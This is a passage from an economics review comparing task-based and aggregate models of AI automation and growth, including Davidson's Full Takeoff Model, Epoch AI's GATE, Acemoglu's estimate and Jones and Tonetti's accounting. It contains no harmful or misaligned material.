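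Modelling technological progress as better capital rather than as automation can reverse a prediction. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's analysis, better capital always raises wages, and it raises labour's share of income if σ is below 1. Automation always lowers labour's share and may lower wages too. In their example, where σ is 0.7 and people and machines are equally good at every task, automation reduces wages whenever the ratio of capital to output is between 2 and 6.5, a range that includes the American ratio of about 3.

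### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas described a similar problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), where he criticised the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. These models contained a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which suggested that permanently higher inflation would keep unemployment permanently lower. Lucas argued that the trade-off came from decisions people had made under earlier policies. If the policy changed, people's expectations and decisions would change too, and the estimated trade-off would no longer hold.

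His argument applies to any model that estimates parameters from past data and then holds them fixed while changing the conditions. The weights in the CES function are such parameters, and they partly reflect firms' decisions about which tasks to automate at past prices of computing power. A forecast of what much cheaper AI will do therefore cannot safely use those weights.

The parallel is imperfect. Lucas was writing about policy and expectations, and he treated technology separately in a footnote, where he suggested that technical change probably makes production functions drift at random. Random drift may be an adequate assumption for forecasting the next few quarters, but it describes a takeoff poorly because the automation share would mostly move in one direction.

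Lucas also explained how a model can forecast well in the short run and still be useless for long simulations. Forecasters in his day kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them to recent errors, so their next forecast was usually good even though the parameters were drifting. An aggregate model of AI could succeed in the same way. If f rises by a point or two a year, a forecaster who updates the weights every January will rarely be far wrong about December, but that accuracy is little evidence that the model can forecast the next decade.

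Switching to a task model does not automatically solve the problem. A task model that extends the past trend in f also relies on a fixed parameter, and σ could change as firms reorganise their work. The task model is better only if σ and the speed of automation are more stable than the weights they determine. This is at least plausible for σ, but harder to believe for the speed of automation, because AI may suddenly become able to do many more tasks.

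### Jones's distribution of ideas

Under some conditions, though, an aggregate function needs no task data. Jones (2005), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, derives one from the production techniques, or "ideas", that firms can choose among. Each technique determines how much output a firm can get from each worker, x, and from each machine, z. In the simplest version, a technique allows no substitution between workers and machines, so L workers and K machines produce the smaller of x × L and z × K.

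Jones assumes that x and z follow Pareto distributions, in which the number of ideas above a given level falls by the same factor each time the level doubles. If x and z are also independent of each other, the best available techniques lie along a frontier:

x^m × z^n = N

Here m and n describe how quickly good ideas become rare, and N rises as people discover more of them. A firm wastes nothing if it picks a technique for which x × L and z × K both equal its output Y. That makes x equal to Y/L and z equal to Y/K, and putting these into the frontier gives

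Y^(m+n) = N × L^m × K^n

So output is a Cobb-Douglas function of capital and labour, with an exponent of n/(m + n) on capital. If m is twice n, the exponent is one third. Each technique uses capital and labour in fixed proportions, but the economy as a whole can substitute one for the other fairly easily because firms can switch techniques. A forecaster would need to know only m, n and the growth of N.

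The result depends on both assumptions about the distribution. In *A new class of production functions*, Growiec lets the two properties of an idea be related, so that techniques that are good for workers may tend to be either good or bad for machines. The Cobb-Douglas result then generally fails. If m and n are equal, the aggregate is a CES function, and in some versions its elasticity is above 1, so capital accumulation alone can sustain growth. Growiec has no data on how the two properties are related, so he cannot say which version is right.

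The Pareto assumption is also a problem for takeoff forecasts. Jones supports it with Samuel Kortum's finding that models of searching for ideas produce steady growth only if the distribution is Pareto. That is a good reason to use it for the twentieth century, but a much weaker one when the question is whether steady growth will end. In Jones's model, new ideas raise N but don't change the exponents, whereas in Zeira's model automation raises the exponent on capital. Using Jones's result for AI therefore means assuming that AI will supply more ideas of the familiar kind without changing the balance between those that favour workers and those that favour machines.

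### When compute can do all the work

Task detail also drops out once automation has gone far enough. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy that has developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work. He assumes that the compute needed for each task eventually becomes finite and stops changing, and that total compute grows without limit. Tasks can combine in almost any way, as long as doubling all of them doubles output.

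Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Growth cannot continue indefinitely unless bottleneck work, which he suggests may include energy production and logistics, expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Supplementary work, which may include crafts and hospitality, can stay the same size without holding back the rest of the economy. He proves that the economy eventually uses compute in all bottleneck work. If it left one bottleneck task entirely to a fixed number of people while expanding everything else, the imbalance would grow until it was clearly worth moving some compute to that task.

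From then on, a worker who does a job that would otherwise take ten units of compute frees those ten units for use elsewhere. People and computers therefore belong to a single pool, and output is proportional to its size:

Y = A × (compute + the compute that human work saves)

A is a constant, and any supplementary work left to people adds a further, limited amount. This result holds whatever function combined the tasks at the start, even one with severe bottlenecks. In the example economy, once f is above X/(L + X), output is L + X and no longer depends on f or σ.

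Output then grows at the same rate as compute. If compute also does scientific research, Restrepo finds that output grows at 1 + 1/β times the rate of compute, with β as in the research equation. If β is 3, compute growth of 30% a year produces output growth of 40% a year.

He takes the growth of compute as given, and so concludes that AGI need not cause a growth explosion, because that would require compute itself to explode. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, however, an economy can buy more machine labour with its own output, and growth accelerates if b + λ/β is above 1. A linear production function makes b equal to 1, so any positive return to research is enough for growth to accelerate. The disagreement about an explosion is therefore about investment, and counting tasks would not settle it.

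Restrepo's result describes where the economy ends up but not when it gets there. If compute is scarce, the economy automates each worker's tasks in order of how much compute they need, and wages change smoothly. If algorithms are the constraint, each breakthrough automates a task at once, and wages can jump up or down. Both paths lead to the same linear function, but the decades before it would look very different to a forecaster.

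His own figures suggest that the transition could take a long time. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21. Even on the lower figure, eight billion brains would have about 80,000 times the computing power of those computers, and compute would have to double about 16 times to catch up. AI may need less compute than a brain for the same work, which would shorten the transition considerably. But as long as people supply most of the pool, the linear formula mostly measures human labour, and the timing of growth still depends on which tasks machines can do.

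### How fast automation has to advance

Between today's economy and Restrepo's, the outcome depends on whether automation keeps up with the supply of machines. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, derives conditions for explosive growth from feedback between research sectors, and finds that bottlenecks do not overturn its result if automation advances fast enough. The threshold is a rate that Aghion and colleagues had worked out for another purpose, to find when capital's share of income stays constant. The ratio of automated tasks to human ones, f/(1 − f), has to grow at

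(1 − σ) × the growth rate of machine input per worker

At this speed, automation shifts weight towards machines just fast enough to offset the falling value of what they make. If the number of workers is constant, output then grows by f% for each 1% that capital grows, as it would in a Cobb-Douglas economy, where no task is a bottleneck. As f approaches 1, output becomes proportional to capital.

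In the example economy, σ is 0.5, so a hundredfold increase in machine labour requires a tenfold increase in f/(1 − f). Starting from 50%, f has to reach 91%, and output rises from 2 to about 60. After another hundredfold increase in machine labour, f has to reach 99%, and output is about 5,100. People still do some of the tasks throughout, and each is as essential as before. But because the same amount of human labour is concentrated on fewer and fewer tasks, those tasks do not hold growth back.

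The condition is harder to meet when σ is lower or machine input grows faster. Suppose machine input grows tenfold every year and f starts at 50%. If σ is 0.5, f has to reach 76% in the first year, 91% in the second and 97% in the third. If σ is 0.1, f has to reach 89% in the first year and 98% in the second. If σ is 1, the condition disappears.

If automation is slower than this, the remaining human tasks limit growth. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks each year and has no other technical progress. Growth settles at a steady exponential rate, and capital's share of income levels off at about one third. Labour earns the other two thirds even as the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero. If σ is 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of about 2%. If automation were much faster, capital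 would be the limit instead, and output would again be proportional to capital.

In this slower case an aggregate model works well, at least for research. Aghion and colleagues show that steady automation turns the research equation with tasks back into Jones's original equation, with a faster-growing supply of researchers. Automating 1% of the remaining research tasks a year, again with σ at 0.5, has the same effect as adding 2% more researchers a year. A single burst of automation instead raises the level of research, but if ideas get harder to find, long-run growth returns to its previous rate.

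All of these results assume that tasks are equally important and that σ is constant, and they take the path of f as given. A forecaster can replace a long list of tasks with σ and the speed of automation, but still has to find out how quickly machines are taking over the remaining tasks, which aggregate output alone cannot show. An economy in which f is about to stall at 90% can have the same output today as one in which f will continue to 99%. With a thousand units of machine labour in the example, the first would eventually produce 93 and the second 926.

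## What do detailed simulations of automation add, and which assumptions drive them?

Detailed simulations estimate how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks. They tie the automation share f to the computing power used to train AI, and model how fast that computing power grows. Two well-known examples are Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE (March 2025). Both calculate f for each year instead of assuming its path. This requires a rule for converting computing power into automated tasks, which nobody has measured.

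### How the Full Takeoff Model works

Davidson's Open Philanthropy report assumes that, with the algorithms of 2020, some amount of compute would have been enough to train AI that does every cognitive task as well as a human professional. His best guess is 10^36 operations. The figure builds on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", a method that estimates training requirements from quantities such as the computing power of the human brain. In this framework, better algorithms only reduce the physical compute needed. The effective compute in the largest training run is therefore a product of three things:

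effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

The growth rates of the three factors add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

Davidson next assumes how much compute AI needs to automate a given share of tasks. He guesses that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, needs 10^32 operations, and that full automation needs 10,000 times more. A smooth curve sets the requirements in between. AI counts as able to automate a task if firms could profitably adopt it within a year of making that a priority, though they could actually adopt it much later, and if there is enough compute to replace the people now doing the task.

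For the third part, production, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three CES functions that combine capital, labour and effective compute: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, so σ is about 0.67. Automating half the tasks then at least doubles output, and multiplies it by 8 if AI labour is unlimited. If AI automates three quarters of the tasks, the corresponding multiples are 4 and 64.

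Davidson also reserves a fixed fraction of tasks for machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. If AI did all cognitive work in unlimited quantities but the economy had no extra capital, output would rise only about sixfold, while hardware research would speed up about 100-fold. He calls these limits a "wild guess". He set the research limit much higher because he thought billions of copies of the smartest minds, running at 100 times human speed, could do far more for research than for the supply of goods. In software research, the scarce equipment is the compute for running experiments.

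At each step, the model calculates the size of the largest training run, uses it to find f, and then calculates how much research and output the economy produces. These results feed into the next step. Once AI can automate 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential and spending on AI grows faster from then on. For example, the labour and capital in hardware research grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%.

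### Where the three years come from

The model's best-known result is that going from 20% to 100% automation takes about three years. Davidson reached this result in stages, so we can see how much each part of the model contributes.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple sum, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, with no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, including AI automation | 5 |
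| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 |

Modelling tasks accounts for the fall from 12 years to five, a factor of about 2.5. A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose f rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in effective compute, and automation speeds up progress by a factor of 1/(1 − f), as in Kwa's model. Without automation, the time needed for f to rise from 20% to 100% is proportional to the distance, 0.8. With automation, it is proportional to the integral of 1 − f over the same range, 0.32, which is smaller by a factor of 2.5. The close match is partly luck, since the full model also includes gains from plentiful AI labour and limits on parallel research. But Davidson says his own results are "strikingly similar" to those of a simple toy model.

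Changes to the inputs shortened takeoff from five years to three. Davidson drew each parameter at random from a range and threw out combinations implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This cut the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold and shortened takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortened it by another year. The results vary widely, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

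The size of the gap affects the forecast about as much as all the modelling of automation. In the simple calculation, companies take roughly eight years to cross a 10,000-fold gap. They cross the first factor of ten quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run, then cross the other three at about 0.4 factors of ten a year. A hundredfold gap would take only two or three years.

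Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the size of the gap is weak. Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", he estimates that a brain ten times larger would add 120 points, enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, which would make the gap a hundredfold. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which would make the gap nearly 100,000-fold. If the hardest tasks require training on work that lasts months instead of seconds, the gap could be larger still. He settles on 10,000 and considers anything from ten to 100 million plausible.

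When he varied one parameter at a time, the compute needed for full automation affected takeoff speed most, followed by the gap. The strength of bottlenecks between research tasks ranked sixth. Lowering the median requirement for full automation from about 10^36 to 10^31 shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7.

Some of the 2023 inputs now look dated. Davidson assumed that the algorithms relevant to full automation doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years, which he called conservative. By 2025, he and Eth put the doubling time for AI software at about six months. Faster software progress would bring full automation forward and shorten takeoff, although a longer takeoff is still possible if the gap is larger than Davidson thought.

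### An odd result from the curve

The assumed curve between compute and the share of tasks automated has a less visible effect. The model's code sets the compute needed for early automation by extrapolating from the gap between 20% and 100% automation. Measured in factors of ten, the compute gap from 5% to 20% is always about 36% of the gap from 20% to 100%, so a forecaster who widens the upper gap also widens the lower one.

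Suppose new evidence suggests that the hardest tasks need 10^39 operations, 1,000 times Davidson's estimate of 10^36, while the requirement for 20% automation stays at 10^32. The model then lowers the compute needed for 6% automation about tenfold, so raising the estimate for the hardest tasks makes investors recognise AI's potential roughly two and a half years earlier.

Davidson defends this by arguing that if tasks lie close together above 20%, they probably do below it too. That is a reasonable default without other evidence, but it fails when the evidence concerns only the hardest tasks. A forecaster might decide that language models can do the first fifth of cognitive work but that the rest needs much more expensive training by trial and error. That is no reason to expect AI to automate the first 5% of tasks sooner. If the early thresholds are instead fixed fractions of the 20% threshold,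 they do not change, and takeoff in this example lasts about 11 years instead of 8.6.

The curve also conflicts with Davidson's expectation that the gap between 1% and 20% automation will be at least roughly as large as the gap between 20% and 100%. In the code, the first gap is only about half as large as the second.

Critics have also questioned Davidson's general lesson from the model that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives earlier, because a wide gap lets weaker AI start speeding up research sooner. This holds if only the gap changes, but the simulation cannot show whether other inputs would change with it in the world. Whatever makes AI hard to integrate into work could slow takeoff and also make people harder to replace in research. For example, takeoff is slower and full automation arrives later if the gap widens to ten million,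 ρ in research falls from −0.5 to −1.25, and longer running time can no longer make up for a smaller training run.

Davidson accepts several other criticisms. He calls it unrealistic that the model moves workers instantly from automated tasks to the remaining ones. He expects delays in moving workers to matter more for the wider economy than for AI research, where he thinks AI will usually take over parts of a job and leave the person to do the rest. He also calls the model's lack of profit incentives a significant weakness, since companies might not earn enough from AI to pay for ever larger training runs. He responds to criticism of the research equation by saying he knows of no better method. The equation gives the same forecast as extending past trends if research spending grows at its past rate, and forecasts faster progress if spending growth speeds up.

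Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because the Industrial Revolution may have automated 70% or more of the tasks people did before it. Davidson agrees with the estimate but doesn't think it undermines the model. In his formula, automating 70% of tasks multiplies output by 3 to 37, and the rise in output per person in industrialised countries since 1800 falls within that range. The Industrial Revolution looks different from an AI takeoff mainly because it took two centuries.

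New tasks are harder for Davidson to handle, because his model defines full automation by the cognitive work of the early 2020s, and people may be doing other things by the time AI can do all of that work. He suggests lowering ρ and raising the compute requirement to cover any new tasks. But the requirement then depends on which tasks exist when AI arrives, and therefore on how long takeoff lasts, which the model is supposed to forecast. Lucas described the same problem in far less detailed models.

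### GATE's three modules

*GATE* keeps Davidson's basic chain from compute to tasks to output but replaces his investment rules with an optimising planner. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* counts more than forty parameters across three modules.

The first module turns money into effective compute. The economy can buy chips, pay for research into better chips, or pay for research into better software. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new chips. The cost of expansion rises steeply with its speed. About 30% of the chips wear out or fail each year, and a limit on how much heat the planet can absorb eventually caps the total.

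The second module turns compute into automation. GATE starts in 2025 with f at 10%. Above a threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same amount to f, about 15 percentage points with the default settings, until f reaches 100% at 10^36.5 operations, a figure that also comes from Cotra's work. Up to a limit, using 100 times more compute to run a model improves its abilities as much as using ten times more to train it. The remaining compute runs "digital workers", and the hardest task needs a billion times more compute per worker than the easiest.

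The tasks in GATE don't represent particular kinds of work. Each task is a position on a line from 0 to 1, and positions differ only in how much compute they need. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the model doesn't specify which tasks are more complex, and so which ones AI will automate first. Evidence that AI is good at programming and bad at plumbing can therefore be used only as a reason to change how compute requirements vary along the line.

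The third module uses a CES function to combine human and digital workers into a single quantity of labour. The default ρ is −0.65, which makes σ about 0.61. A Cobb-Douglas function then combines labour with capital, which has an exponent of 0.35. General technology stays constant.

The value of ρ is important because it controls bottlenecks in this task-based model, but it is a reduced-form estimate and doesn't come from observing tasks. Epoch took a range of published elasticities for the aggregate economy, from 0.45 to 0.87, and roughly averaged the corresponding values of ρ. Like the refitted equation in the previous section, such estimates can mix the effects of substitution with those of past automation.

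The planner chooses how much the world consumes, how much it invests in each kind of capital and research, and how to divide compute between training and running AI, so as to maximise the long-run welfare of a representative household. In the default version, it knows exactly how much automation each amount of compute will bring. The program finds the best plan by starting from a guess and improving it step by step. Unlike in Davidson's model, investment in GATE responds to the value of future automation without a fixed wake-up date. GATE also produces AI investment far above anything the world has tried.

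### Growth long before full automation

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, under the default settings, growth in world output can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, when AI has automated between about 50% and 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to hold growth back for longer.

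They then switched on three frictions together. The first reduces the return developers see from research, because others share the benefits. The second makes investors think automation is equally likely to stop at 30% or continue to 100%. The third prevents workers from switching tasks when AI takes over theirs. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive at around full automation.

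Most of this pattern follows from the task formula and the speed of automation. If digital workers are plentiful in every automated task, total labour is close to its ceiling, which is proportional to (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ)). With GATE's σ, the exponent is about −2.54. If capital keeps pace, output grows at roughly

2.54 × (yearly rise in f) / (1 − f)

If workers cannot change tasks, the people whose tasks AI has automated no longer help with the rest, and 2.54 falls to 1.54. Suppose f rises by five percentage points a year, a speed chosen to match the first of GATE's figures. The formula then gives these annual growth rates:

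| Tasks automated | Workers move freely | Workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 12% |
| 40% | 24% | 14% |
| 50% | 29% | 17% |
| 70% | 53% | 29% |

In the left column, growth passes 30% shortly after half the tasks are automated, in line with GATE. In the right column, growth is 14% at 40% automation, close to GATE's 12%. The fit is rough, because f doesn't rise at a constant speed in GATE, and if capital didn't grow at all, f would have to rise by nearly eight points a year to give the same result. Still, σ and the speed of automation account for most of a growth pattern that took more than forty parameters to simulate.

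The formula also explains why bottlenecks seem so weak. However poorly tasks substitute for one another, workers who move to the remaining tasks raise output there. Even at a ρ of −5, the most severe setting recommended in GATE, the multiplier is still 1.2, and growth at 30% automation is about 9% a year if f keeps rising by five points. If workers also cannot move, the multiplier drops to 0.2 and growth to about 1.4%. Potlogea and Ho tested their three frictions with ρ at its default value. Their conclusion that growth survives bottlenecks is therefore well supported if bottlenecks are moderate or workers can move, but much less so if bottlenecks are severe and workers cannot move.

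The rest of the model determines how fast automation proceeds. Automation rises 15 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, so a rise of five points a year requires effective training compute to slightly more than double annually. A planner who can spend the whole world's output can achieve that fairly easily. If automation rose less with each increase in compute, or if investors were less willing to spend before seeing results, growth would be much slower with the same σ.

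The frictions never stop automation. In the version with uncertain investors, the planner allows for the possibility that progress will end at 30%, but in the simulated world it always continues to 100%. Epoch built the model this way to study the transition to full automation. GATE can estimate how the fear of a plateau affects investment, but not how likely a plateau or full automation is.

### What Epoch concedes

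In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this "far too aggressive to be plausible", and with 2027 only weeks away, they are clearly right. They added the frictions partly to make such results less extreme, but they also worry that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks will just be forcing the answer to look reasonable.

Part of the excess comes from assuming that AI without a body can replace people in every task. *GATE*'s developers acknowledge in their announcement of the model that many tasks will also need equipment such as robots, and they recommend treating the results as a qualitative picture. Epoch AI likewise says in its guide to the online version that the outputs are conditional on the assumptions and are not its own forecasts. It also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the best plan, and suggests changing the inputs slightly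 to check whether a surprising result holds.

In other respects, GATE may be too conservative. It holds general technology constant, so AI raises output by adding labour, not by inventing better production methods outside computing. *GATE* explains that if technology could improve, growth would accelerate towards infinity for many parameter values, and the planner's calculation cannot easily handle unlimited future consumption. Growth in models of this kind tends to level off after full automation. In GATE, this happens because of what Epoch left out to keep the problem solvable, so it is not evidence about the shape of a real takeoff.

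GATE also cannot produce a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense, because its research equation makes software progress depend on research spending and leaves out the automation share f. The equation's λ is only 0.14. Epoch obtained this value by multiplying 0.4, an estimate from the chess program Stockfish, by 0.35 to account for how little extra research labour more money buys. Doubling spending therefore speeds up software progress by only about 10%, and a tenfold speed-up would need about 14 million times as much spending. Potlogea and Ho note that software efficiency can rise by several factors of ten within a year only if the whole economy grows by roughly 1,000% a year.

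A low λ makes sense while money mostly buys the time of scarce human experts. Once AI can do the research, money can buy more copies of it, but GATE still keeps λ at 0.14. Davidson's model gives software research its own set of tasks and lets AI take them over, and he thinks a software explosion is more likely than not after full automation. The two simulations disagree here because Davidson's includes the feedback from AI to software research and GATE leaves it out. Their agreement elsewhere is weaker evidence than it seems, because GATE takes the idea of the compute gap from Davidson and both rely on Cotra's estimate for full automation.

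### The reviewers' objections

Epoch asked two outside experts to review the model, and their criticisms differed. In *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt finds the model too conservative. He argues that its assumptions effectively ignore superhuman performance, such as AI that does better research than people or builds chip factories much faster. When he ran the online version, even its 95th-percentile scenario was less aggressive than the takeoff he considers most likely. He also could not tell which of the many details mattered, and asked whether including the compute for running AI made any difference.

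The economist Ben Golub, whose review Epoch AI also published, is much more positive. He calls the distinction between hardware and software improvements critical for understanding investment, and says that to his knowledge no earlier model included it. The added detail is useful here because a planner who expects better chips next year has a reason to wait before buying, while better software makes the chips the planner already owns more valuable.

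Golub doubts that labour is what the economy accumulates in GATE. An AI worker exists only while a program is running, and anyone can switch it on or off, whereas the algorithms and chips last. Treating algorithms and chips as what accumulates doesn't require different equations, but it fits more naturally with the growth models economists already use, in which ideas and capital drive growth.

Golub's main objection is to the constant ρ. As AI improves, it may change from doing routine work for experienced people to supervising or replacing them, so how much people and AI need each other would change during the simulation. New tasks may also appear, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. Golub thinks many qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed or differed widely across the economy. If he is right, adding more tasks of the same kind to the line from 0 to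 1 would not help much, because the model would still lack information about how the tasks fit together.

Golub also asked for a simpler model. He admires how Charles Jones often begins a paper with a simple version of the model that isolates one large implication. After reading about GATE, Golub did not have a short, clear explanation of its main mechanism to give a colleague.

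## Why do task-based models give such different growth forecasts?

In GATE, world output can grow by more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by less than 1% in total over a decade. Both forecasts come from task-based models, so modelling tasks cannot explain the gap.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on Hulten's theorem, a result that applies to any economy that uses its resources efficiently. If some tasks become slightly cheaper, total productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) rises by approximately

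the tasks' share of GDP × the average cost saving in them

If kneading makes up 5% of a bakery's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the bakery saves 5% × 10% = 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution doesn't appear in this formula, because after such a small change the bakery would gain very little by reorganising its other work.

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI can affect about 20% of tasks. Firms could profitably automate about 23% of these within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of GDP. In experiments, AI tools cut labour costs by a little under 30%, and labour makes up about half of all costs, so he puts the total saving at just over 14%. Multiplying this saving by the 4.6% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

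Acemoglu's estimate is small mostly because of these inputs. Even if AI did all of the 4.6% of tasks at no cost, the formula would give a gain of only 4.6%. An exact calculation with GATE's elasticity, in which workers move to the remaining tasks, gives about 13%, still little more than 1% a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

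A more basic objection is that the formula measures a single saving on a fixed set of tasks. Acemoglu allows separately for the new investment that higher productivity would encourage, and still expects AI to add less than 2% to GDP over the decade. He leaves out improvements to machines in tasks they already do, because he thinks generative AI applies to different tasks. He also leaves out useful new tasks, partly because AI may create harmful ones too. He excludes research because he doubts that AI will bring large scientific advances within ten years.

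His estimates of exposure and cost savings describe the AI of 2023, for which these omissions were easier to defend. In slides from May 2026, Jones notes that Claude Opus 4.5 does better than any human on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam. A forecast for 2034 that assumes AI can do only the tasks it could do in 2023 is therefore likely to be too low.

### Growth accounting with tasks

Later improvements matter because a machine may save almost nothing on the day it takes over a task. A firm switches when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker, so at that moment its costs are the same either way. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that if automation proceeds smoothly, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. They express this as

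productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline includes growth from people getting better at their tasks and from all other sources. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

To estimate the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken over each one. In American private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

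In the aggregate production function, workers in private business became 2.3% more productive each year. Automation contributed 1.7/(1 − σ) percentage points of this growth by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, that is 2.4 points, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1% a year. Total productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

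Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much growth the economy would have lost if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after the starting year.

| Sector and starting year | Remaining tasks automated per year | Productivity growth per year | Machines' lead, points per year | Growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
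| Agriculture, 1950 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, 1987 | 4.2% | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade, 1987 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, 1987 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

The loss in private business is so large because better machines on a fixed set of tasks soon stop mattering. By 2023, capital would have earned almost none of the sector's income, compared with an actual share of 42%. (The loss is smaller in most industries partly because the calculation stops automation there in 1987, which leaves less time for it to build up.)

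Jones and Tonetti describe the figures for the machines' lead as lower bounds. That description assumes that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex mathematics, tend to be easy for machines.

ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is much weaker. If it is twice the true rate, the machines' lead in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the lead in software becomes negative. Changing σ matters less, since the lead is still 2.2 points if σ is 0.1 and rises to 6.2 if it is 0.5. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. That version put the lead at 5 points or more in every sector, while the March version has a minimum of about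 3.

### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti make their forecast by adding a feedback loop to their accounting. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines much more than they improve people. Machines therefore become cheaper than people for more tasks. Output rises, which pays for more research.

The January version used a single set of assumptions, based on the historical record. Its main result was that income would be only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than if growth stayed constant. Later versions changed these figures only slightly. The first row below also uses Jones's February slides.

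| Version | Extra income in 2040 | In 2060 | In 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January paper and February slides | 4% | 19% | 55% |
| March paper | 3% | 13% | 35% |
| May slides | 4% | 15% | 38% |

The March version also added a much faster scenario, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The May slides raise growth in 2040 to 13%. The January headline therefore no longer reflects the range of outcomes Jones and Tonetti think possible, though it remains close to their slow scenario.

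An elasticity below 1 delays growth in both scenarios. Suppose machines could do an unlimited amount of some tasks that now earn a share s of income, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP. Unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1% if σ is 0.3 and by only 2% if σ is 0.5. Unlimited cognitive labour, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by about 19% if σ is 0.3, 50% if it is 0.5 and 238% if it is 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones also gets 19% in a later essay, but from automating half of all inputs. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

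"Nothing else changed" is a strong condition because it means that the displaced workers produce nothing elsewhere. If they could do the remaining work equally well, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ), and unlimited cognitive labour would add as much as 79% instead of 19%. The 19% figure is useful for the first few years, but not as a forecast of where the economy settles.

In the full simulation, workers do move. If capital's share of income is stable, automating 1% of the remaining tasks adds 1/(1 − σ)% to output per person, or 1.43% when σ is 0.3. Growth can therefore accelerate only if firms automate a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year. That fraction rises slowly because the remaining tasks are the ones machines do worst and ideas get harder to find.

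Jones and Tonetti condense the result into one number, Φ (phi), which can be estimated roughly from

Φ ≈ [people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)] / growth of total output

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. People improve by 0.5% a year in both scenarios, and output initially grows by 3%. Φ is (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or about 1, in the slow scenario and (0.5 + 5.7)/3, or about 2, in the fast one. Their more exact figure for the slow scenario is 0.95, just below the threshold, so growth doesn't explode. It eventually rises to 19% a year, but is only about 2.5% in 2075.

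In January the same scenario was above the threshold. The prediction about whether growth eventually explodes therefore reversed in ten weeks, while the forecast for 2060 changed by six percentage points. As with Ord's equation, a parameter that determines long-run growth can have little effect on growth over the next few decades.

The same is true of tasks that machines can never do. Jones and Tonetti simulate three economies: one automates every task, one leaves 3% of tasks to people forever, and one approaches full automation without reaching it. Output explodes in the first and eventually grows at about 0.5% a year in the second. But in the slow scenario, income is almost identical in all three for the next 75 years.

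### Innovation aimed at bottlenecks

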